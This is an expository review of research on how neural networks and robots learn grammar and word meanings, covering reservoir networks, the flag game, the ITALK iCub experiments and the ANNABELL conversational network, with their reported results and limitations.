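"The cat chased the dog" and "The dog was chased by the cat" describe the same event, but a learner that knows only "cat", "dog" and "chase" cannot tell who chased whom in either. In English, word order and small items like "was", "by" and "-ed" carry that information. These function words and endings are few and recur constantly, so a learner could learn to recognise them early.

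*Real-Time Parallel Processing of Grammatical Structure in the Fronto-Striatal System* (Hinaut and Dominey, 2013) describes a network that works out who did what to whom using only grammatical words, word endings and word order. The program replaces every noun and verb with the same marker and puts the real words in a queue. "The dog was chased by the cat" becomes "the _ was _ -ed by the _", with "dog", "chase" and "cat" in the queue. The network then has to identify the first word in the queue as the one acted on, the second as the action and the third as the one who acts. Putting the words back gives chase(cat, dog). The same pattern works for any nouns and verbs, including ones that are new to the system.

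At each step the network computes

$$x(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,x(t)+\alpha\tanh\big(W_{res}\,x(t)+W_{in}\,u(t+1)\big)\qquad\quad y(t)=W_{out}\,x(t)$$

where $u$ is the current word or marker, $x$ is the activity of the network's units, $\alpha$ sets how quickly new input replaces the trace of earlier input, and $y$ is the report on who does what. The connections $W_{in}$ and $W_{res}$ are random and never change. A word's effect on $x$ depends on what came before it, so different word orders leave different traces. Only $W_{out}$ learns, by a single linear regression, which is fast enough to handle thousands of sentences. Hinaut and Dominey's earlier work had managed nine sentence patterns. They compare the random part to the brain's frontal cortex and the learned part to the striatum, a structure beneath it.

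For their main test, Hinaut and Dominey wrote a small grammar that generated 462 sentence patterns. Each has a main clause with one to three participants and sometimes a relative clause, like "that bit the cat". They included every order of the roles, so many of the patterns are odd English, such as "Walking was the giraffe that thinks". A network of 1,000 units learned all 462 without error. This alone proves little, because the network had 42,000 adjustable connections and could have memorised them. They therefore held out a tenth of the patterns from training at a time, and counted the roles the network got wrong and the sentences with at least one wrong role.

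| Training material | Wrong roles | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| The 462 patterns | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| The same patterns with their words scrambled | 73.4% | 99.9% |

The scrambled patterns were just as easy to memorise, but a network trained on them failed on new ones, so the success on the real corpus must come from the corpus's grammar. The two error rates also show that the mistakes were clustered. The network got three quarters of the new patterns completely right and made several mistakes in many of the others. Most sentences have ten or twelve roles to decide, so if the wrong roles had fallen at random, more than 60% of such sentences would have contained at least one. ANNABELL, a network taught by conversation, was later tested on the same 462 patterns.

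With a much larger corpus of 90,582 patterns, the network got about 22% of new sentences wrong after training on an eighth of the corpus, and 15% after training on half. About 12% of the patterns were ambiguous, so the error rate could hardly have fallen much below that. The system is not grounded, because it produces a list of roles and another component must link a word such as "dog" to actual dogs.

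### "And", "or" and "not"

Function words raise a question for anyone who thinks that words get their meaning from what a learner senses and does, since nobody can point at an "or". Yamada, Murata and colleagues (2017), in *Representation Learning of Logic Words by an RNN*, tackled it with a version of a Japanese children's game. A simulated robot holds two flags of different colours, chosen from red, green and blue. An instruction names one or both colours, then "up" or "down", then "true" or "false". "Red up true" means raise the red flag, and "red up false" means lower it, so "false" does the work of "not". With "and" between the colours, the robot must move both arms, and with "or" it must move either one. ("Not" itself appeared in a second task, for which the researchers recorded the movements of a real robot.)

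The flag game has 576 possible situations, each a combination of flags, instruction and arm position. A single recurrent network received the words one by one, along with the colours in each hand and the angles of the arms, and learned to predict the next arm angles. It received no signal marking the end of the instruction or the start of the movement. With 300 units, it handled nearly every situation.

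Negation was the harder logical problem, because neither "up" nor "true" specifies an action without the other. "Up true" and "down false" both mean raise but share no words. The main patterns of variation in the network's internal activity followed the words themselves. A weaker pattern grouped "up true" with "down false", and "up false" with "down true", so the network represented the required action as well as the words.

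The training examples for "or" contradicted one another, because the correct response to the same instruction was sometimes the left arm and sometimes the right, at random. In the 48 situations where either arm would do, the network almost always moved one arm instead of half-raising both. It moved the left arm in 45.4% of trials and the right in 52.5%, and failed in 2.1%. After an "or", its activity reached an unstable point between two stable ones, like a ball on a ridge between two valleys, and leftover activity from earlier instructions tipped it towards one action or the other.

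So a network can learn a word that doesn't refer to anything visible from how it changes the actions other words call for. But the rule it learns is specific to this game. In English, "don't raise the green or the blue flag" forbids raising either flag, whereas the robot's correct response to "green or blue up false" was to lower one of them.

Yamada and colleagues also trained the network on only half of the situations. It then followed many of the new "and" and "or" instructions, but got only about a third of the new single-colour instructions right, no better than chance. The difference arose because the instructions only named colours the robot was holding. "Red and blue" therefore always meant both arms and "red or blue" always meant either, so the robot could obey both without looking. Only single-colour instructions, such as "red up true", required it to combine a word with what it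 saw, by checking which hand held the red flag.

### Small vocabularies and ready-made pairs

Sugita and Tani's robot had nine words, Cangelosi and Riga's sixteen, and the robot in the flag game nine. The held-out tests are a partial answer to the objection that any method would work with so few words, because a system that had only memorised its lessons would have failed them, as the network trained on scrambled sentences did. They do not show whether the method would work with a child's vocabulary.

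That depends on how the number of examples needed grows with vocabulary. The simulated robot with 36 actions generalised fully after learning 21 of them, or 58%. If every vocabulary needed the same share, a learner with 1,000 verbs and 1,000 nouns would have to experience 580,000 of the million possible pairs. But a learner that fully understood how verbs and nouns combine would need only one complete row and one complete column of the grid, which is 11 of the 36 actions, or 1,999 of the million pairs. Hinaut and Dominey's results are encouraging, since their network learned about as much from an eighth of the large corpus as from nine tenths of the small one. However, the large corpus contains many near-copies of the same pattern, and the network did not have to connect any word to the world.

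Another fair objection is that the experimenters supplied the pairs of sentences and actions. Yamada and colleagues make the same point about their own line of research, in which people designed the sentences and matching behaviour in advance. The learner therefore did not have to find words in a stream of sound or work out what a speaker was talking about, the two tasks described in the previous section. The experiments can still test whether a learner can find reusable parts in the examples it gets, but they are poor evidence about how a child gets such examples.

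Hinaut, Petit and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the acquisition and production of grammatical constructions through human-robot interaction*, slightly reduced the experimenters' control over the language. They connected a network like Hinaut and Dominey's to the child-sized robot iCub, which performed random actions while a person said the command that would have produced each one. They also asked five people with no training to watch a film of someone moving objects and say what commands they would give a robot. The resulting 380 sentences contained 86 function words, compared with the eight that the robot's network had started with.

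A single network of 1,000 units got 58.5% of new sentences wrong on average. The researchers' best figure was 35%, but it counts a sentence as wrong only if ten separate networks all failed on it, and in use nobody would know which of the ten was right. The networks handled short, simple commands far better than elaborate ones. Even so, some correctly interpreted new sentences in which "before" reversed the order of two actions (as in "Before grasp circle point triangle"), "it" referred back to an object, or "twice" meant repeating an action. The five people were talking to a film, so they never found out whether the robot had understood them and had no reason to rephrase anything.

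## A humanoid robot taught by ordinary people, 2008 to 2019

The five people who supplied commands for Hinaut's network were talking to a film, but the ITALK project (Integration and Transfer of Action and Language Knowledge in Robots) sat people with no training in robotics across a table from the robot that was learning. The European Union funded the project from 2008 to 2012, and Angelo Cangelosi, whose simulated robot had learned "grab" and "carry" from definitions, coordinated it. The learner was usually iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a toddler, designed for research on development. It can turn its head and eyes, smile, frown and reach for things. *The ITALK Project* (Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as studying how learning to act, learning from other people and learning language support one another.

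### The roadmap and its deadlines

Cangelosi, Metta and colleagues argued in *Integration of Action and Language Knowledge* (2010) that a robot needs the full range of skills, from handling objects to understanding other people's goals, to develop proper language. Models trained on text have since produced fluent language with almost none of these skills. The argument may still hold for children, or for words grounded in perception and action.

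The same team set goals for the next twenty years in action, language, social learning, and the integration of all three. They meant the list to be flexible and expected the stages to overlap. The language goals are listed below, with target dates counted from 2010.

| Due | What a robot should learn to do | Reached in the ITALK work? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Learn whole phrases with a verb and an object from demonstrations, find their parts and recombine them | Yes, with few words |
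| 2014 | Do the same for the five basic sentence types of English | No |
| 2016 to 2018 | Learn through scripted language games, sharing attention and taking turns with a person | In part |
| 2020 | Learn from more varied speech, with words in the proportions found in child-directed speech | No |
| 2025 | Infer what a speaker wants and believes | No |
| 2030 | Learn tense and other complex grammar from realistic amounts of speech | Not yet due |

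Sugita and Tani's robot had come close to the 2012 goal seven years early. ITALK researchers reached it in simulation, where a robot obeyed commands it had not trained on with movements it had never made. They then taught iCub to follow commands like "reach the green object" by approving or disapproving of its attempts. The 2014 goal called for five sentence types, but Broz and colleagues report only commands and adjective-noun pairs. The project also ran a language game with iCub, but the robot received its input from a touch screen. In the latest experiment described below, from 2018, the robot still took only one word from each sentence, so the goals for 2020 and 2025 remained far off.

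Some goals in the other areas were more modest. One social goal for 2014 was a program that detects when a person is tutoring the robot, and the project built it. Another covered several uses of "no", and the project's researchers worked on two of them.

The project ended with a demonstration that combined four of its systems in one iCub. The robot first handled objects and learned their names from a person, then learned words for actions and properties while the person described what it was doing. Finally it learned some simple grammar and built complex actions out of simple ones. Broz and colleagues describe this demonstration without giving scores. Two years later, in *Embodied Language Learning and Cognitive Bootstrapping*, Lyon, Nehaniv and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that the project's separate studies did not yet form a connected whole. The evidence for what the robots learned therefore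 comes from single experiments, each testing one part of the problem.

### From babble to the sounds of words

Babies babble before they talk, and the speech they hear gradually shapes their babble. Lyon, Nehaniv and Saunders (2012), in *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, tested one mechanism that could lead from babble to the sounds of whole words. Their robot, DeeChee, had to learn only what some words sound like, not what they mean.

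Thirty-four people, most of them university administrators or doctoral students from other subjects, each talked to the robot in two four-minute sessions. The blocks on the table were different colours and had shapes on them. The researchers asked the participants to teach the robot the names of the colours and shapes in their own words, as if it were a small child. Each participant had first spent about ten minutes training the speech recogniser on their voice.

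The robot alternately babbled for four seconds and listened for four seconds. The recogniser turned the participant's speech into a string of phonemes with no breaks between words or syllables. The program then extracted every stretch that could be a syllable and added one to a running count for each. From "a red box" it would extract "a", "ar", "re", "red", "e", "ed", "bo", "box", "o" and "ox".

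To babble, the program first chose at random among four syllable shapes, which were a vowel alone or a vowel with consonants before it, after it or on both sides. It then chose a syllable of that shape with a probability proportional to its count. If it had heard three such syllables one, three and six times, their chances were 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. The syllables a participant said most often therefore became more and more common in the babble.

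Praise also affected what the robot babbled. The researchers asked most participants to make an approving comment when they heard a real word in the babble. When the recogniser detected a phrase like "well done", the program picked one syllable from the robot's last utterance, taking into account how often and how recently the participant had said it, and stored it in a vocabulary. The stored word became an option alongside the four syllable shapes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "red" accounts for a tenth of all the syllables heard with consonants on both sides. Before the program stores it, the chance that the next syllable of babble is "red" is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. Afterwards there are five options, and if the choice among them is even, the chance rises to 1/5 + 1/5 × 1/10, or 22%.

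With one participant this worked much as intended. The robot produced "red" among four other syllables, she said "well done", and the program stored "red". "Green" and "cross" followed. But the program also stored three non-words, because the speech recogniser had made errors and she praised the robot generously. The same problems appear in the totals for all 34 participants.

| | Total |
|---|---|
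| Useful words the robot uttered, such as colours and shapes | 79 |
| Useful words it stored after praise | 25 |
| Other real words it stored, such as "this" | 22 |
| Non-words it stored | 55 |

Only a quarter of the stored items were words that people were trying to teach. The robot stored a third of the useful words it uttered, usually because the participant did not notice the others in the babble. Some participants praised whatever they heard, one of them ten times in the first four minutes. The total number of words each participant spoke ranged from 83 to 876, and one person stopped teaching shapes and colours and gave a history lesson on the fall of Constantinople. The researchers simplified the instructions from one group of participants to the next. The last two groups taught the robot slightly more useful words than the earlier ones, but with six or seven people in each group the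 difference could be due to chance.

Counting syllables favours words like "red", even though "the" and "and" are much more common in English. Lyon and colleagues attribute this to the way people speak, pronouncing content words clearly and in much the same way each time but slurring the small words. An earlier analysis found 80 different pronunciations of "and" in four hours of telephone conversation. The count for "and" is therefore split among many forms, while "red" is counted mostly as one. Variable pronunciation could thus help a learner find the words that carry information.

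The robot began with no vocabulary but some built-in knowledge of English. Its recogniser already divided sound into English phonemes, and its program contained the structure of English syllables, including which groups of consonants can begin a syllable (such as "gr") and which can only end one (such as "ks"). The program could store only syllables with consonants on both sides, because 20 of the 24 useful words had that shape. This made the task easier but ruled out "blue" and "circle". The researchers also supplied the list of approving phrases and a rule that the robot should respond to them.

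The experiment had no control in which the babble stayed random. English allows thousands of different syllables, so luck alone would rarely have produced "green", but the experiment did not measure how rarely. Like DeeChee, CELL had to find words in a stream of phonemes, but it did so by matching them with what was in view. DeeChee's vocabulary had no connection with the blocks, and praise for "red" would have counted just as much if the participant had been holding a green block.

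### Posture as the link between a word and an object

Toddlers can learn the name of an object that is out of sight, though this is harder than when they can see it. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) proposed that the position of the learner's body links the word to the object. If a child always turns left to look at a toy and hears a new word while turned left, the shared posture could connect the two.

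They built this idea into iCub as three maps, each a group of connected units. One map responded to words, one to the look of objects, and one to posture, meaning the angles of the eyes, head and torso. Links between units in different maps grew stronger when the units were active together. The word and object maps had no direct connection, so any association between a word and an object had to pass through the posture map.

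The experiment followed a procedure that psychologists use with toddlers. A person showed the robot one object on its left and another on its right, twice each, so that it turned to look at them. With both objects gone, the person drew the robot's attention back to the left and said "modi". The objects then reappeared in their usual places. For the test, the person put both objects together in a new place, the researchers briefly cut off the camera signal, and someone said "modi". The word activated the posture of looking left, which activated the appearance of the object that had been there, and the robot turned to that object in its new place and reached for it.

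Four further versions each changed one thing to test whether the association depended on posture. In each version, the researchers ran 20 copies of the robot's network, each starting from random connections, and tested each copy four times. They also ran four of the five versions with 64 toddlers aged about 16 months, 16 per version. The toddlers' objects were a cube with coloured beads in it and a plastic garlic press. In the versions where the named object was out of sight, the experimenter hid the two toys in separate buckets, tapped the bucket holding the toy to be named and said "modi" three times. A random choice would be right half the time.

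| What happened during learning | Robot chose correctly | Toddlers chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner heard the name while looking at the absent object's usual place | 71% | 71% |
| The two objects swapped places partway through | 46% | Not run |
| As in the first row, but the learner sat down or stood up for the naming | 42% | 41% |
| The object was in view during the naming, but in the other object's usual place | 36% or 42% | About the same |
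| As in the row above, but the learner sat down or stood up for the naming | 61% | About the same |

Morse and colleagues give the robot's result in the fourth row as 42% in their text and 36% in a figure caption. They report that robots and toddlers differed by no more than two percentage points in any version. Toddlers in the fourth row did significantly worse than chance, presumably because the place reminded them of the wrong object.

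The close match in the percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the robot's learning rate to fit the children's data. Still, a rate eight times as high gave the same general pattern. The prediction about sitting and standing is more interesting, because an earlier model that also linked words to objects through location did not specify whether location was relative to the room or to the body, so it predicted nothing about posture.

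Distraction could also explain the toddlers' results. A toddler whose parent lifts her to her feet just before the naming may be too distracted to learn anything from it. She would then choose at random, both when the posture change is supposed to hurt (third row) and when it is supposed to help (fifth row). Neither score differed reliably from chance. Morse and colleagues accept that the effect of a posture change could have other explanations. A change of posture that clearly raised toddlers' scores above chance would be better evidence for their account.

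The robot depended on posture because the researchers designed it with no other way to link a name to an object. The experiment does show that a robot built this way can learn a name through its posture and still use the name when the object has moved. The researchers also gave the robot a speech recogniser that assigned each word its own unit, and two objects it could easily tell apart by colour, a red ball and a yellow cup.

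### Stages without a switch

The robot's learning rules stayed the same throughout the posture experiment. Children's abilities often seem to arrive in stages, though, and models that cover several stages typically have a setting that switches from one to the next. In *Why Are There Developmental Stages in Language Learning?*, Morse and Cangelosi (2016) argued that no such switch is needed. They combined earlier robot versions of infant experiments into a single iCub model, which went from skills that come before language to basic language skills without any change of settings. The model used the Epigenetic Robotics Architecture, a general scheme of linked maps like those in the posture experiment.

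They explained the stages by the way learning, behaviour and the environment affect one another, and described two mechanisms. In neural readiness, earlier learning changes the network until it can support something new. For instance, a word cannot form a lasting link with an object while the map of objects is still rearranging itself. Perceptual readiness means that a learner has to perceive what a task depends on before it can learn the task. Existing skills also matter, because learning to look towards an object gives a robot experiences it could not have had before.

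Steady improvement in several skills can look like a sudden jump in word learning. Suppose that a learner can pick up a word only if it recognises the sound, recognises the object and looks at the object in time, and that these successes are independent. If it manages each 10% of the time, it will manage all three about once in 1,000 attempts. At 50% each, it will manage all three one time in eight, and at 90% each, almost three times in four. Even if each skill improves at a steady pace, someone who counts only the words learned will see almost nothing for a long time and then a burst.

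This agrees with the pooled eye-tracking data from infants, in which word recognition improved smoothly with age. The model shows that stages can appear without a switch, but children may still have one, since the brain also matures for reasons unrelated to learning. The model's designers also decided which maps the robot had and what input each map received. Many of the robot's lessons came from experiments psychologists had designed to bring out particular abilities in infants, so the order of the stages may partly reflect the order of the lessons.

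### Learning to say "no"

"No" is among the first ten words that children say, but there is nothing to point at when teaching it. A network in the flag game had learned that "false" reverses a command, whereas toddlers mostly use "no" to refuse things. A robot can refuse only if it has some equivalent of not wanting something. In *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) therefore gave iCub a simple form of motivation, a number between −1 and 1, to test two ideas about where children get the word.

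One idea, from the psychoanalyst René Spitz, is that a child feels frustrated when a parent forbids something, associates the frustration with the "no" it has just heard, and later uses the word to refuse. The other idea is that parents put a child's reluctance into words, as in "No, you don't like that one", so the child hears "no" when it is already unwilling.

Ten native English speakers took part in the experiment on forbidding, and ten others took part in an earlier experiment without forbidding. Each person had five sessions of about five minutes and did not know that the research was about negation. The researchers asked them to teach the robot the names of shapes on five boxes and to imagine that it was two years old. The robot's program treated some boxes as liked, some as disliked and one as neutral, and the assignment changed every session. The robot smiled and held out its hand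 when someone held up a liked box, and frowned and turned its head away when shown a disliked one.

In the first three sessions of the forbidding experiment, two or three of the boxes also carried coloured dots, which only the participant could see. The researchers told participants that the robot must not touch these boxes and showed them how to push its arm back. When the arm sensed a push, the robot's motivation became negative and it frowned. In the last two sessions nothing was forbidden.

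The robot could not hear during a session. Between sessions, software picked the most prominent word in each of the participant's recorded utterances, judged by pitch, loudness and length. It stored each word with a record of the robot's actions, sensor readings and motivation at the time. In the next session, the software compared the robot's current state with these records about 30 times a second. A word gained points whenever its record was the best match, and the robot said the word once it had enough points. Each participant's robot started with an empty vocabulary, so every word it said came from that participant.

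The robot's frowns had a large effect on what people said. "No" was among the ten most common words, whereas it ranked only 50th in a very similar earlier experiment whose robot showed no emotions. Among the prominent words that the robot could learn, "no" ranked second in the experiment without forbidding and fourth in the experiment with it. Forbidding looked like the best source of the word, since every prohibition contained a negative word, and that word was the most prominent one in 61% of prohibitions, a higher share than in any other common kind of negative remark.

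However, forbidding made the robot worse at using "no". Two people judged from the recordings whether each "no" was appropriate. They rated 65% to 70% of the robot's negative utterances as appropriate in the experiment without forbidding, but only 30% in the experiment with it. The judges did not agree very often (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

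Förster and colleagues traced the cause to timing. Their robot could associate "no" with frustration only if it was frustrated while the participant was speaking, which happened in just 18% of prohibitions. In 46% of cases participants did not push the arm at all, and in another 12% they spoke before they pushed. Often they just held the box out of reach. The robot's program could not register that it had failed to get something, so its motivation stayed positive, and it stored "no" along with smiling and reaching. It would later say "no" when offered something it liked. When participants commented on the robot's apparent feelings, by contrast, its motivation was negative about two thirds of the time.

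If children learn by simple association, Spitz's idea has a problem, because a parent's "no" may well come before the frustration it causes. A child might instead learn that the word predicts being stopped, but for that the child would need to have goals and notice when someone blocks them. Or an angry tone might upset the child directly, in which case simple association could still work. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing when parents say "no" relative to when they step in and when the child gets upset, and the researchers found no study that had measured this. In some home videos on YouTube, parents only spoke, while in others they also physically restrained the child.

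The robot learned the word "no" and some suitable occasions for it, but the researchers provided its likes and dislikes, its facial expressions and the method of choosing which word to store. If a participant asked "Do you want the heart?" and the robot said "no", the judges could count that as a good answer, even though the robot had not heard the question and was reacting only to the box. For the same reason, saying "no" to the robot could never make it stop.

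### Do people teach a robot as they teach a child?

Förster and colleagues suspected that their participants were reluctant to touch the robot, whereas a parent would not hesitate to touch a child. Other ITALK studies compared how people talk to children and to robots. According to Broz and colleagues, people adjust their speech mainly to what they think the robot can do. Childlike behaviour influences their speech much more than a childlike body, which does not by itself make people talk to the robot as they would to a child.

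In one study the robot looked at whatever was most eye-catching, and people did not begin to tutor it. When the researchers made it look and reach in response to what the person was doing, people taught differently, and the robot's behaviour in the first few moments mattered most. In another study, participants' speech became more like child-directed speech over several sessions as they discovered how little the robot could do. People could therefore teach two robots with identical learning programs quite differently because one of them looks back at its tutor at the right moment. This makes it hard to compare learning methods across experiments with untrained tutors unless the robots also behave alike.

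## ANNABELL, a network taught by conversation, 2015

Angelo Cangelosi, who coordinated the ITALK project, also helped design ANNABELL (Artificial Neural Network with Adaptive Behavior Exploited for Language Learning), a neural network that has no body and converses in typed sentences. ANNABELL answers questions from facts that its teacher typed in earlier, so it has to use the question, unlike ITALK's iCub, which said "no" without hearing the question. In *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language*, Golosio, Cangelosi and colleagues (2015) cast the network as a four-year-old girl, told it about her family and taught it to answer questions about them.

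### The parts of the network

The researchers wanted to model how people process sentences mentally, so they based the network's layout on research on working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while doing something with them. In 1974 the psychologists Baddeley and Hitch divided working memory into a store for words, a store for images and locations, and a central executive that controls what goes in and out of both. In 2000 Baddeley added a buffer that combines words, images and other information in time order. In a rival model, Cowan treated working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory, with a focus of attention that holds about four items. McElree argued that the focus holds only one item. Oberauer's model accommodates both views, with about four items directly available and a narrower focus that selects one.

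ANNABELL follows Baddeley's layout but leaves out images, and its focus of attention holds up to four words.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Phonological store | Holds the sentence the network is working on |
| Focus of attention | Holds up to four words, for looking something up or building an answer |
| Goal stack | Keeps tasks that the network cannot finish at once |
| Comparison structure | Registers when the same word appears in two of the parts above |
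| Long-term memory | Keeps every sentence the network has read |
| Central executive | Selects the next step |

Golosio and colleagues use a task from memory research, adding two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4, to explain why these parts might be enough. A person keeps the instruction in mind, attends to the 6, recalls that six plus two equals eight, says "eight", then returns to the digits for the 3. A person can answer a question in the same way, by attending to a word, using it to recall a sentence, taking a word from that sentence, and so on.

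The researchers call each step a mental action. The central executive carries out an action by opening gates between parts of the network. For example, neurons between the phonological store and the focus of attention pass on a word only while they also receive a signal from a "gatekeeper" neuron. Neuroscientists have found similar gates in the brain's cortex. The designers fixed which gates each action opens, but the network has to learn which action to take in each situation.

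ANNABELL has 2.1 million neurons and 33 billion possible connections. Only a few neurons are active at any moment, so learning changes few connections, and the program stores only the changed ones. By the end of training, it stored 27 million, fewer than one in a thousand. This made the program over a thousand times faster and let it run on a single computer with a graphics processor. After training, it still took 9.5 seconds on average to answer a question.

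### How a lesson works

The network has five modes of operation. In acquisition mode, it takes in a sentence one word at a time. In association mode, it stores the sentence in long-term memory and links it to every group of up to four neighbouring words in it. "The turtle is a reptile" contains fourteen such groups, and the network can later use any of them to retrieve the sentence.

In exploration mode, the network skips a random number of words in the current sentence and copies a random number of the following words into the focus of attention. It may then output these words or use them to retrieve a stored sentence, on which it can repeat the process. It stops when it produces the teacher's target words or after a fixed number of attempts. In reward mode, the network replays the steps that reached the target and strengthens the link between each situation and the action it took there.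 In exploitation mode, it uses these links to answer without help.

An appendix to Golosio and colleagues' June 2015 preprint traces a lesson in which the teacher types "tell me a reptile", and then a test with "tell me a mammal".

| Mental actions | In the lesson | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skip two words and copy the next two | "a reptile" | "a mammal" |
| Retrieve a sentence that contains them | "the turtle is a reptile" | "the dog is a mammal" |
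| Skip one word and copy the next | "turtle" | "dog" |

The teacher can also set targets along the way. In a similar lesson on mammals, the teacher first asks for the word "mammal", then for the sentence "the dog is a mammal", then for "dog", and finally gives the reward. These targets greatly reduce searching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network picks the right words to copy once in 40 attempts. Two right choices would take about 1,600 attempts on average if the network had to make them in a row, but only about 80 with a target after each choice.

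So the teacher supplies the answer and often the steps that lead to it, and the network finds out which of its own actions carry out those steps. This is much more help than a parent usually gives, because a parent can correct a wrong answer but cannot tell the child which memory to consult.

### What the reward changes

ANNABELL's reward strengthens the choice of actions that led to the answer "turtle", and the same actions lead to "dog" when the question is about mammals. A simpler design would strengthen the link between the question and the word "turtle", so the network would learn one answer to one question. After a single lesson about one animal, ANNABELL could name a member of each of the six animal groups in its lessons. When the teacher repeated a question, the network generally named a different animal.

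The connections change according to a simplified form of Hebbian learning, the principle that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. For each rewarded step, the program takes an unused neuron in the central executive and sets its connection from every neuron in short-term memory (the first four parts in the table above and a few smaller ones) to $+W$ if that neuron is on and to $-W$ if it is off. It also connects the new neuron to the action that earned the reward. The new neuron thus records one situation and what to do in it.

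In a later situation, a rule called k-winner-take-all switches on only the $k$ records with the strongest input. Each of these records counts as a vote for its action, and the network carries out the action with the most votes.

The strength of a record's input depends on how much the present situation resembles the recorded one. Suppose that part $m$ of short-term memory always has $A_m$ neurons on, and that $C_m$ of those now on were also on in the recorded situation. Each of these adds $W_m$ to the input, and each of the other $A_m-C_m$ subtracts it. The total over all the parts is

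$$y=\sum_m W_m\,(2C_m-A_m)$$

Since $A_m$ never changes, the record that overlaps most with the present situation gets the strongest input. For example, the part that holds the incoming sentence has ten positions, each with one active neuron, which is a "blank" neuron if the position is unused. Suppose that $W$ is 1 and the record is of "tell me a reptile". "Tell me a mammal" matches it in nine positions, three words and six blanks, and contributes 2 × 9 − 10 = 8. "Where is the elbow" matches it only in the six blanks and contributes 2.

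Golosio and colleagues prove that this makes the central executive equivalent to a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the $k$ known cases most similar to a new one and gives it their most common label. With a very large set of examples, this method makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier, but ANNABELL had only 142 training questions. The researchers stress that the central executive makes statistical decisions and does not follow rules written in advance. Changing $k$ made no difference to the scores, so in effect the network was repeating what had worked in the most similar situation it had stored.

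Choosing a sentence from memory by similarity alone can lead the network to the wrong sentence. Suppose it has learned to add two with the help of "six plus two equals eight", and now has to add three to seven. Its long-term memory contains "seven plus two equals nine" and "seven plus three equals ten". The first is more like the sentence from the lesson, because it also contains "two", but it gives the wrong answer. The comparison structure prevents this error by detecting whether the third word of the sentence matches the number in the instruction, as it did in the lesson. Only "seven plus three equals ten" has that match. The researchers gave signals from the comparison structure about five times the weight of the others, the value that worked best, so the match counts for more than the shared word.

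### "Is your friend younger than you?"

ANNABELL answered this question with "no, she is older". The teacher had led it through similar questions beforehand. Its stored sentences also included an instruction for questions about whether someone is younger or older, "you should compare your age with his age". The network has no special component for counting, comparing numbers or choosing pronouns, so it has to rely on stored sentences for these too. Golosio and colleagues list the facts needed for the answer, and the table puts them in a natural order.

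| What the network needs | Where it finds it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Who the friend is | "Letizia is your friend" | Letizia |
| The friend's age | "Letizia is five years old" | five |
| Its own age | "you are four years old" | four |
| Which number is larger | Its lessons in counting | five, so the friend is older |
| The right pronoun | A sentence that Letizia is a girl, and one about pronouns | she |

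These lookups replace the contents of the phonological store several times, and the goal stack can keep the original question available in the meantime.

The preprint describes the pronoun step in more detail, using the question of what Max is doing. The teacher leads the network from "Max" to "Max is a male name", then from "male" to a sentence giving "he" as the pronoun for a male person, and so to "he". A partial reward marks this as an unfinished answer. The network then returns to "Max" and retrieves a sentence about his going to the theatre, which supplies the rest. After this lesson, which used only a man, the network also answered correctly about Elisabeth, beginning with "she", by following the same route through different stored sentences.

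The network therefore combines several facts to reach an answer that no single sentence contains. It can do so because the teacher typed each fact in a form that fits the route. Golosio and colleagues acknowledge that the system is very sensitive to word position, since skipping two words lands on a different word if the sentence begins differently. They say that scanning sentences one word at a time reduces this problem but does not remove it.

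### Five sessions of typed sentences

Training consisted of five sessions, each on one subject. In each session the teacher first typed in statements and then taught the network to answer questions about them. Testing began only after all five sessions, so the network also had to retain what it learned in earlier sessions through the later ones.

| Session | Statements | Training questions | Test questions |
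|---|---|---|---|
| People | 225 | 68 | 284 |
| Parts of the body | 122 | 16 | 75 |
| Categories of animals | 117 | 8 | 144 |
| Conversation | 114 | 32 | 29 |
| Errands in a virtual house | 167 | 18 | 168 |
| Total | 745 | 142 | 700 |

The girl's world contains twenty other people, among them her parents, a sister, four grandparents and her friend Letizia. The statements give their ages, jobs and favourite things. Golosio and colleagues based some of this material on a checklist that parents fill in to help identify toddlers with delayed language. The session on the body, based on the same checklist, defines 33 body parts and describes where they are. The session on categories sorts 62 animals into six groups and describes some of them as big, fast or dangerous, so that the network can answer "tell me a big reptile" with "crocodile".

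All of this, including the test questions, comes to about 8,900 words. A child who hears a few million words a year hears that many in about a day. But the comparison makes ANNABELL's learning look more efficient than it was, because every sentence it received was short, correct and relevant to a later question.

ANNABELL started with no vocabulary, but its mental actions were built in, and they amount to a ready-made method for finding information in sentences. Golosio and colleagues' description of the network as a *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of grammar or of what any word means, is therefore true only of its vocabulary. The teacher also prepared the text. Questions began with a question mark, only names had capital letters, and a hyphen separated endings from stems, as in "write -ing". CELL and DeeChee had to find words in a stream of sound, whereas ANNABELL received its words already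 separated, and some of them divided into their parts.

### How it scored

To test the first three sessions, the researchers sorted the questions into groups of at least four with a similar structure. They trained the network on one or more questions from each group and tested it on the rest. They did this four times with different selections. An answer counted as correct only if both its grammar and its meaning were right.

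They then replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the material with random strings of letters. The four trained networks read 5,352 of the resulting statements and answered 4,028 questions about them with no further lessons.

| Subject | Correct with real words | Correct with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Parts of the body | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Categories of animals | 95.3% | 76.7% |

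Every test question closely resembled a training question, so the scores with real words show that the network could apply a learned route to new people and things, but not that it could answer new kinds of question.

Invented words are not a much harder test for ANNABELL than real ones, because the network gives each word a code unrelated to every other word's code. Its code for "dog" is no more like the one for "puppy" than the one for "Thursday". A random string means as much to the network as a real word did before the first lesson. The test does confirm that the network's routes do not depend on particular words. A child who knows what a puppy is can guess a good deal about a kitten, but ANNABELL's codes rule out such guesses. The researchers suggest that codes reflecting similarities between words would help but would need many more connections and much more computing time.

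The researchers do not explain the drop on categories. The four networks got 885, 887, 887 and 887 of the 1,156 questions right. These similar totals suggest they all failed on the same kinds of question.

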